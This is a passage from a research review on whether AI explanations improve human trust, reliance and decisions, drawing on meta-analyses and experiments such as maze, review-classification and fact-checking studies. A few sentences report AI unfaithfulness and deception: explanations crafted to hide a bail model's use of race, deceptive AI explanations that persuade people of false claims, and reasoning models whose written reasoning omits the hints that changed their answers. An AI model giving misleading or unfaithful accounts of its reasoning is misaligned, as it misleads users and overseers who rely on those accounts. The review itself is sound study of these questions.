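| Felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations raised trust almost as much as the real ones, and slightly more people felt they understood the algorithm. Both steps of the usual account therefore took place, although people had learned nothing about how the app worked. The mediation analysis by Truss and colleagues could not distinguish this kind of rise in understanding from a real one.

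With ten people per group, the differences between empty and real explanations could easily be due to chance. Trust was somewhat stronger in the group with real explanations, where six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the group with empty ones. All the participants had a background in IT, and choosing a poor lunch carried no risk. Eiband and colleagues therefore present the result as a reason for larger experiments.

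Later experiments with empty explanations have had mixed results. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), one found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them, while another found that they made people much more likely to agree with an AI. In the paper's own work on chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones, but this result is about learning, not trust.

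A misleading explanation is more dangerous than an empty one because it gives people a false reason to approve of the model. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They wrote explanations that left out both and named correlated features instead. Such explanations can still predict the model's outputs well. People with expertise in the field were far more willing to trust the model when they saw this version than when they saw that it used race and gender. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can also strengthen people's belief in false claims.

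People sometimes reject bad explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI's prediction with a bogus explanation, designed to sound plausible without reflecting how the AI worked. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Many people have opinions about Eurovision songs, which may make them harder to persuade than people judging an unfamiliar loan or X-ray.

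Language models make this problem more pressing, because they can write a convincing reason for almost any answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's account of its own answer only looks like an explanation and may give people false confidence. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how faithful such accounts are by adding hints to exam-style questions. When models changed their answers to match a hint, their written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. A language model can also misreport how another model works, as in the credit explanation that never mentioned the loan's size. Readers who see only the text are unlikely to notice either kind of error.

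### When a change in trust is useful

More trust helps when people have too little. A doctor who ignores an accurate system will miss diagnoses it could have caught, and an explanation that persuades her to take the system seriously may help patients even if she reads only part of the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that explanations could help introduce AI where it is more accurate than physicians, but warn that they may also encourage excessive trust. None of the ten studies they reviewed tried to establish how much trust would be right.

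The study of sleep professionals shows how hard it is to decide whether more trust is warranted. Without explanations, the professionals trusted the AI less than their own scoring. Kraft and colleagues found that the AI clearly outperformed the average professional when judged against the clinical standard it was trained on. By that standard, the professionals trusted the AI too little, and explanations helped by raising their trust. But the AI did no better than the average professional when judged against the consensus of the nine scorers, which makes the case for raising trust much weaker.

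An explanation can also help by lowering trust, for example when it reveals that a credit model relies on postcodes. In a study that measured only the rise in trust, this would look like a failure. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who write that interpretable models "could also engender distrust" and that such models are meant to let people decide whether trust is justified. On this view, a pooled correlation near zero might be a good sign, if it combined rises in trust for good models with falls for bad ones.

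Two experiments from 2019 give little sign that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones in this way. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. When the explanations made little sense, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen its results. A model can be right for reasons that look strange to people, so an accurate explanation may lead them to trust it less than they should.

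*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of them. They lowered trust in the most accurate classifier, perhaps because people expected human-like reasoning and instead saw words that were only statistically linked to the answer. No explanation changed trust in the worst classifier, which people could already see was nearly always wrong.

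## Whether explanations improve reliance and decisions

Haag's meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from separate experiments, gives the most direct estimate of how much explanations improve decisions. It covers 33 studies in which people chose between set answers, and it measures performance as the share of decisions they got right. People decided more accurately with explained AI advice than with no AI, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Explained advice improved accuracy only slightly over the AI's advice alone, with an SMD of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

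The practical size of an SMD of 0.09 depends on how widely people's scores vary. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged beer reviews with an AI's help and got nearly 90% right, with a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points. With that spread, an SMD of 0.09 is about half a percentage point, or one more correct decision in every 200.

If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with AI-only support about 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. For an SMD of 0.52, the figure is 64%. The two SMDs come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would not give the exact contribution of the advice itself, but the advice clearly accounts for most of the benefit.

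### How well the small gain holds up

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were unclear methods of random assignment, participants excluded after being assigned to a group, and no analysis plan written in advance. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns, and four had a high risk.

| Explanations compared with AI-only support | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
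|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the differences between risk levels were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the average gain only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07, but its interval then includes zero, so the remaining results are consistent with a very small gain or none. The much larger gain over having no AI isn't due to weak studies, since it was 0.62 in the studies at low risk of bias.

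Some of Haag's other checks are more favorable to explanations. Leaving out any single result kept the average between 0.08 and 0.10, and a test for publication bias found no sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Five of the 68 comparisons were unusually far from the rest. Without them, the average was 0.10, and the share of variation that reflects real differences between studies fell from 50% to 15%. Most results were thus fairly consistent with a small effect, and these five accounted for much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

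Only feature attributions had a significant effect of their own, but this doesn't show that they work best. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and the interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include the average for attributions. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. For example, a list of influential features may suit someone classifying a case quickly, while a counterfactual may suit someone exploring how a model behaves. This is plausible, but the pooled studies did not test it.

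The analysis also has limits that no check can remove. It covers only tasks with set answers, and it leaves out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support. In some studies, people with AI-only support also saw the AI's confidence in its answer. That score can itself warn people about doubtful advice, so the explanations in those studies were compared with a stronger alternative.

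### Two other pooled analyses

An earlier meta-analysis found almost the same average from much less evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. Eleven comparisons, with 999 observations in total, gave an SMD of 0.07 for explained predictions over AI predictions alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The abstract reports "no effect of explanations", but the interval was wide enough to include a gain three times the size of Haag's estimate. Haag's result is more precise because it draws on many more participants. It does not independently confirm the earlier one, since the two analyses share some articles.

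Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably lie. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could help considerably in one setting and do considerable harm in another, even though the average effect was near zero. In the comparison with unaided people, the average effect was 0.59, but the prediction interval still extended below zero. The worst result came from an experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and did worse with AI predictions and decision rules than on their own.

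The two meta-analyses also define explanations differently. Haag treated advice with a confidence score as AI-only support, whereas the 2022 analysis treated the score as a form of explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, everyone who had AI advice saw the AI's confidence. Under the 2022 definition, those experiments had no AI-only group, so they could not contribute to the comparison that matters most for XAI, between AI advice with and without an explanation.

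In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did much better than people without it (SMD 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (SMD −0.23). People with AI often fell short of the AI alone because they overruled it when it was right.

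Explanations made hardly any difference to either result. In the supplement to their preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues give these averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| People with AI, compared with | Experiments with explanations (142 effect sizes) | Experiments without explanations (228 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the person or the AI alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
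| The person alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because it compares two collections of results that may differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. For example, if researchers tend to add explanations when a task is difficult, the difficulty could hide a benefit of the explanations. Haag avoids much of this problem by comparing groups within the same experiment.

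Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. That may be premature, because *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the same studies, suggests that explanations may work better when people find out whether their decisions were right.

### Why accuracy can rise without better judgement

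Explanations are supposed to improve decisions by helping people tell right advice from wrong. For example, a loan officer who sees that the model treated a missing income as zero can overrule it. But an explanation may also make her more likely to accept the model's advice whether it is right or wrong.

For yes-or-no decisions, the net effect follows from simple arithmetic:

change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

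Here a is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, r is the rise in how often people follow right outputs, and w is the rise in how often they follow wrong ones. In the earlier invented example, a was 80%, r was 2.5 percentage points and w was 15, so the result is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 15 = −1, a loss of one percentage point.

If explanations make people follow all advice 5 percentage points more often, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 4 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, but by only 1 point with one that is right 60% of the time. In both cases, people become no better at spotting errors. An experimenter who uses a very accurate AI can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even when they only make people more compliant.

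Bansal and colleagues made a related criticism of earlier research. They listed eight studies in which AI advice with explanations had improved people's performance, but in all eight the AI would have done even better alone. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 87%. Those participants would have done best by always following the AI, so anything that made them follow it more would have looked helpful.

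### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and its users were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online for three experiments. In two, participants classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly, and people working alone in pilot studies got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. The third experiment used 20 logic questions from a guide to the US law school admission test. The AI answered 65% of these questions correctly, and people answered 67% correctly.

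Participants had a reason to think for themselves, because they received a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right and copying the AI would have left them below that mark. They also earned five cents for each correct review and found out after each decision whether they had been correct.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw one of several kinds of explanation. For the reviews, one version used LIME to highlight the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. Another highlighted words in favour of both answers, and an "adaptive" version did so only when the AI was less confident than usual. Some participants instead saw highlights that a human had chosen, in case the automatic ones failed only because they were poor. Humans wrote all the explanations for the logic questions, because no automatic method gave sensible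 ones.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. People who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the book reviews or the logic questions either. The human-chosen highlights did not do significantly better than LIME's, so poor automatic explanations can't be the whole problem.

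This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This might happen even when the AI is right far more often than it is wrong, because people already accept most right advice, which leaves little room for improvement, while an explanation can still persuade them to accept many of the wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected.

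The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people working alone to avoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less, though they say other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

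With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure of its answer, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting a wrong answer only helps if people can then find the right one, and on a logic question with four options, they still have three to choose from.

More participants called the AI's help useful when they saw explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with human-chosen highlights said the help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A company that tested its system only by surveying users would probably have kept the explanations.

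Haag's small average fits these results, but it pools overall accuracy without separating right advice from wrong, so it can't show how often the gains and losses cancel. Other experiments support the idea that explanations make people more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, people given explanations followed advice slightly more overall but were hardly better at overriding wrong advice. The book reviews show that the gains and losses don't always cancel.

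### Transparent models

A model simple enough to read might be a better safeguard than a post-hoc explanation, because people can see how it really works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this idea by asking people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants could see how much weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only the price it predicted.

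Some of the models' errors were large. One apartment had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model estimated $1.19 million (83% too high) and the eight-feature model about $1.10 million (69% too high). If transparency works as its supporters hope, people who can see the weights should be more likely to notice such errors.

Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output than people who could not see inside it, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped. They were also less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes. A likely reason is that the weights and numbers took up attention they might otherwise have given to the apartment itself.

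Bansal and colleagues cite figures from the same research that show how hard it is for people to improve on a decent model. People who estimated prices without the model were wrong by $331,000 on average. With its help, their average error fell to $232,000, but the model's own error was $200,000. In most cases, then, they would have done better to keep the model's price, and they needed to recognise the few cases where it was badly wrong. Seeing the weights doesn't show them which cases those are, because a linear model applies the same weights to an ordinary apartment and to a very odd one.

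Neither Haag's analysis nor the 2022 one can show whether this result is typical, because both left out tasks in which people estimate a number, and most of the studies Haag pooled used post-hoc explanations. There is therefore much less evidence on whether inherently interpretable models improve decisions than on whether post-hoc methods do. Inherently interpretable models still have the advantage of being faithful, which matters to an auditor or regulator who has time to study them, but it is less clear that a busy user benefits.

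### Clinicians

Results from medicine are similar to Haag's average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They read 82.5% of the scans correctly on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction, a significant improvement. When they also saw which parts of the scan had most influenced the AI, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

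The neurosurgeons worked under the three conditions in sequence, with the explanations last, so even this small gain could have come partly from practice. Haag excluded experiments of this kind for the same reason, so this result is separate evidence for the same conclusion. It is fairly good evidence, since the participants were specialists doing work close to their own.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more encouraging result, but all the AI advice in the study was correct. In the formula above, a equals 1 and the second half is zero, so anything that makes clinicians follow the advice more often must improve their accuracy. The study can therefore show that explanations help clinicians overcome unjustified doubts about good advice, but not whether the same explanations would lead them to accept a wrong diagnosis. The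 paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

### When one form of explanation raises reliance

More recent research has looked for better forms of explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared ordinary counterfactuals with newer interval counterfactuals, which give ranges instead of single values. In an invented example, an ordinary counterfactual might be that the model would have priced a house €50,000 lower if it had a living area of 95 square metres and a garden of 20. An interval counterfactual might be that the lower price would apply to any living area from 90 to 100 square metres combined with any garden from 15 to 25. The ranges could help people better understand how the model behaves around a particular case.

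Röber and colleagues recruited 236 participants online for the experiment and divided them into four groups. One group received no explanations, and the other three received SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. All four groups used the same AI, a random forest that predicted house prices in a data set modelled on the Dutch market.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the house's details, the AI's price and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the details and estimated both the true price and the price the AI would give. They received feedback after every house in these two rounds. For the last 30, they chose whether to set the price themselves or let the AI set it. Each error in this final round lowered their score, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

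In the final round, people who had received interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had received no explanations (p < 0.01). SHAP scores and ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect. In the statistical model, interval counterfactuals multiplied an individual's odds of choosing the AI by about 54. The figure is probably so large because many participants chose the same way nearly every time, and it does not mean that the groups' rates differed 54-fold. The difference disappeared in the half of the trials where Röber and colleagues hid three of the house's ten features, because people in every group handed most of those decisions to the AI.

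Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the other explanations, but their data don't fully support this. In the first round, people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than people without explanations (p < 0.05), and people with ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). The researchers found no significant differences when they compared the kinds of explanation with one another. Results for two explanations that work about equally well can fall just on either side of the conventional threshold.

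The increase in reliance probably brought participants closer to the true prices in this experiment, because they generally made larger errors when they set the price themselves than when they left it to the AI. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, and some may have trusted it too little. If so, interval counterfactuals corrected this, though telling participants the AI's accuracy might have done the same with less effort.

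There is little sign, however, that people became better at judging when to rely on the AI. In the second round, participants with interval counterfactuals predicted the AI's prices no better than the others did, which makes it less likely that they knew where it would fail. In the final round, participants appear to have chosen between themselves and the AI before they saw its price. Their choices therefore measured a general willingness to delegate, perhaps adjusted for how unusual a house looked, rather than their judgement of a particular piece of advice.

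The AI was also equally accurate for all participants. If interval counterfactuals had raised reliance just as much on a model that was usually wrong, they would have done harm. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. It would also help to ask participants for their own estimates in every trial, including those they hand to the AI. Researchers could then count how often each person delegated when the AI's estimate was closer to the actual price and kept the decision when their own was closer.

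## Conditions under which explanations help people catch AI errors

Explanations barely improve accuracy on average, but in some experiments people who saw them accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute the difference to effort. They argue that people can usually check advice but accept it unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

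### The costs and benefits of checking

Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and solve the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes no effort but leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words. A simplified version in symbols shows when checking is worth the effort. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, b the value of a right answer to the person, s the effort of solving the task, and c the effort of checking the explanation. Suppose that a check always reveals a mistake, and that the person then solves the task correctly.

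value of accepting = (1 − e) × b

value of solving alone = b − s

value of checking = b − c − e × s

Checking is therefore better than accepting the AI's answer when c is less than e × (b − s), and better than solving the problem alone when c is less than (1 − e) × s.

In an invented example, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents, and solving the task takes effort worth 12 cents. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth 40 cents on average, and solving the task alone is worth 38. A third option is to check the answer and solve the task only if the AI is wrong. This is the best choice, worth 45.6 cents, if checking takes 2 cents' worth of effort. If the explanation is so hard to follow that checking takes 10 cents' worth, this option is worth only 37.6 cents, and the person does better to accept whatever the AI says. People don't work this out explicitly, but the account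 predicts that their behaviour will shift as the effort and rewards change.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the AI's answer took about as much effort as doing the task. In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photo. The explanation listed the AI's estimates for the ingredients, but checking every ingredient is no quicker than judging the whole meal. They make a similar point about Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where the reviews were easy to judge without help and the written arguments for the logic questions were hard to follow.

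### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five online experiments with 731 people in total. The task was to find which one of four possible exits connected to the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The usual explanation was a line drawn from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

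In the first experiment, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The line made no difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve. It reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected it to reduce overreliance in the medium mazes, but found no clear reduction.

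The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace through the maze step by step. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written route than with the drawn line in both medium and large mazes. The written route was no better than no explanation.

Another experiment made the AI's mistakes in the large mazes easier to see. In one version the line stopped at the wall it should not have crossed, and in another it turned blue after the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the result rests on about 45 decisions. A line that changes colour whenever the AI is wrong is also closer to an alarm than to an ordinary explanation, because a real system could draw it only if it had already detected its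 own mistake.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for correct answers was higher. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The drawn line again reduced overreliance.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. The lower amount changed after each choice until the two options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn line in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn line than for a written route. They evidently valued explanations that saved them work. But the line had not clearly reduced overreliance in the medium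 mazes, so people may give up credits for an explanation that doesn't help them catch more errors.

These experiments are good evidence for the account because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and the reward themselves, and registered their hypotheses in advance for every experiment except the one with the blue line. How far the results apply outside mazes is less clear. Everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP scores don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. A clearer chart of the scores would be easier to read, but the reader still might not be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

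### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare a marked path through a maze to a mathematical solution that is hard to find but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection.

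A list of feature scores describes how the model reached its answer but, unlike the path, doesn't let people check that the answer is right. If a loan officer sees that the length of the loan added 25 percentage points to an applicant's risk, she may agree that long loans are risky, but she still doesn't know whether this applicant will repay.

The format of an explanation matters less than whether it lets people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two examples of highlighted text. In one, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights give a believable reason for a wrong answer. In the other, an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can quickly confirm the answer.

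Feature scores can still expose a mistake when they reveal an absurd reason, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this happens too rarely to help much, because wrong answers often have believable reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer. Even if they don't reject it, they have to solve the case from scratch.

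To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Where it didn't, they did so in only three of 24 cases, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did so too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and whether an explanation allows a check is partly a matter of judgement. The test would be stronger if people who didn't know the results did the sorting.

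When people can recognise a correct answer every time they see one, even a poor AI is useful. They accept its correct answers and solve the remaining cases themselves:

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy without the AI. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, where the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%, the same formula gives about 88%. This is an upper estimate of what better explanations might achieve, because it assumes that people check the AI's answers perfectly and don't tend to fail on the same questions as the AI.

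Most real tasks allow only partial checks. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of a route would still save enough work to help. But they expect a line to one exit to help very little if people had to find the nearest of three, because people would still have to find the routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve this problem. Fok and Weld have not tested either prediction.

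Some decisions can't be checked when people make them. Two loan applications may look identical, yet one applicant repays and the other defaults, and no explanation could have helped the loan officer predict which would default. Fok and Weld therefore object to counting every accepted mistake as overreliance. If the model is more likely than the officer to be right about such applicants, she should follow it, even though some will default. But an experimenter who judges her this way has to estimate how accurate she and the model each are on similar cases, which is harder than counting accepted mistakes.

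Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, being able to check the AI's answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. A valid path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, even if the AI found the exit by some other method. This doesn't apply to the loan officer, who can't check the prediction itself and so depends on an accurate account of how the model made it.

### Source evidence in fact-checking

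Fact-checking is closer to everyday work than solving mazes is, and people can often check the AI's answer by reading the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider eight claims each. A fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged each claim true or false from two documents, and it was wrong about half of the claims. Everyone saw the model's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open both documents. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

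One group received no further explanation, a second read why the model reached its verdict, and a third read what made the model more or less certain. One claim, for example, was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict stated that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation and that, according to the original, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. Participants could open the document to confirm this.

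| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong predictions used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| People who opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The written explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. But people who had explanations were much less likely to open all the documents, so they seem to have partly replaced the documents with the explanations. That may have saved them effort without leading them to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Across all groups, participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source.

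Warren and colleagues conclude that having access to the documents let people evaluate the AI successfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group without the documents. Participants also used more than a third of the wrong predictions, even though they could open the sources with a click.

The experiment does show that people read sources when it is easy. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. In this experiment, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. The cost-benefit account would predict this, although Warren and colleagues suggest that participants may also have seen fact-checking as more important than the tasks in the earlier studies.

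In trial sessions, the researchers first asked people to judge whether the claims were true or false, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction. People may have little need for the AI's verdict when the sources are short and easy to consult.

The experiment also appears as a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Its overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance needs confirmation, because Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation within each of the three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35. A clearly positive overall correlation would then require large differences between the groups, but the explanations had no significant effect on either trust or reliance, so one set of figures may have the wrong sign.

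### Learning from outcomes

People who can't check an answer right away may still learn from how earlier cases turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Only ten told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical participant had no practice and judged about 30 cases in a single session.

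The table gives the average difference in performance between people with AI and whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The differences are SMDs corrected for small samples, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) in brackets. Positive numbers mean people with AI did better.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
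| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

In studies with explanations, the estimated difference between having and not having feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference. They suggest that explanations direct people's attention to the relevant features of a case, and that feedback then teaches them when to rely on the AI or themselves.

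This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The interval for studies with both explanations and feedback includes zero, and no study gave feedback to only some participants. The ten studies with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have tended to use weaker AIs. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, so weaker AIs could produce the same pattern.

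When people working with an AI do better than either would alone, that also doesn't show that the explanations helped. In Bansal and colleagues' study, where all participants received feedback, people working with the AI did better on the beer reviews than either alone, whether or not they saw explanations.

The claim is now worded more cautiously. The December 2025 title called human learning "crucial", and according to the abstract, explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback. The revised title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, fits the evidence better. The maze experiments also count against "only". Participants received feedback during practice but none in the main part, where the drawn line still reduced overreliance in large mazes.

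Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have.

### Warning people about a model's limitations

If people can't learn from outcomes, developers can still warn them where a model is likely to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such warnings with 418 adults in the UK. Each participant reviewed an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The screen showed the AI's estimate of the probability of melanoma, how similar the image was to the AI's training data, and which parts of the image had most influenced the estimate.

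Participants received one of five introductions: no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a warning. The warning explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same. For every lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Ventura and colleagues then measured how far these ratings were from the AI's actual performance.

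People who received the warning differed from people who saw no examples in how closely their ratings for individual lesions matched the AI's performance, but only on some performance measures. The two groups also differed on a general trust questionnaire, but not once the researchers accounted for people's existing tendency to trust AI. Ventura and colleagues consider their hypothesis about warnings partly confirmed. But people who received the warning did not differ significantly from those who saw the same mix of examples without it, which is the fairest comparison for testing the warning.

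The particular lesions that people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. There were five sets of 15, and the AI happened to be more accurate on some sets than on others. On average, the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how well the AI was doing. But part of the effect may come from the calculation, because the AI's accuracy on each set was one of the benchmarks, and the distance from it would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

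There was also no sign that people got better at judging the AI as they saw more lesions, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so it is unknown whether a warning would have helped them catch mistakes.

### Making people think first

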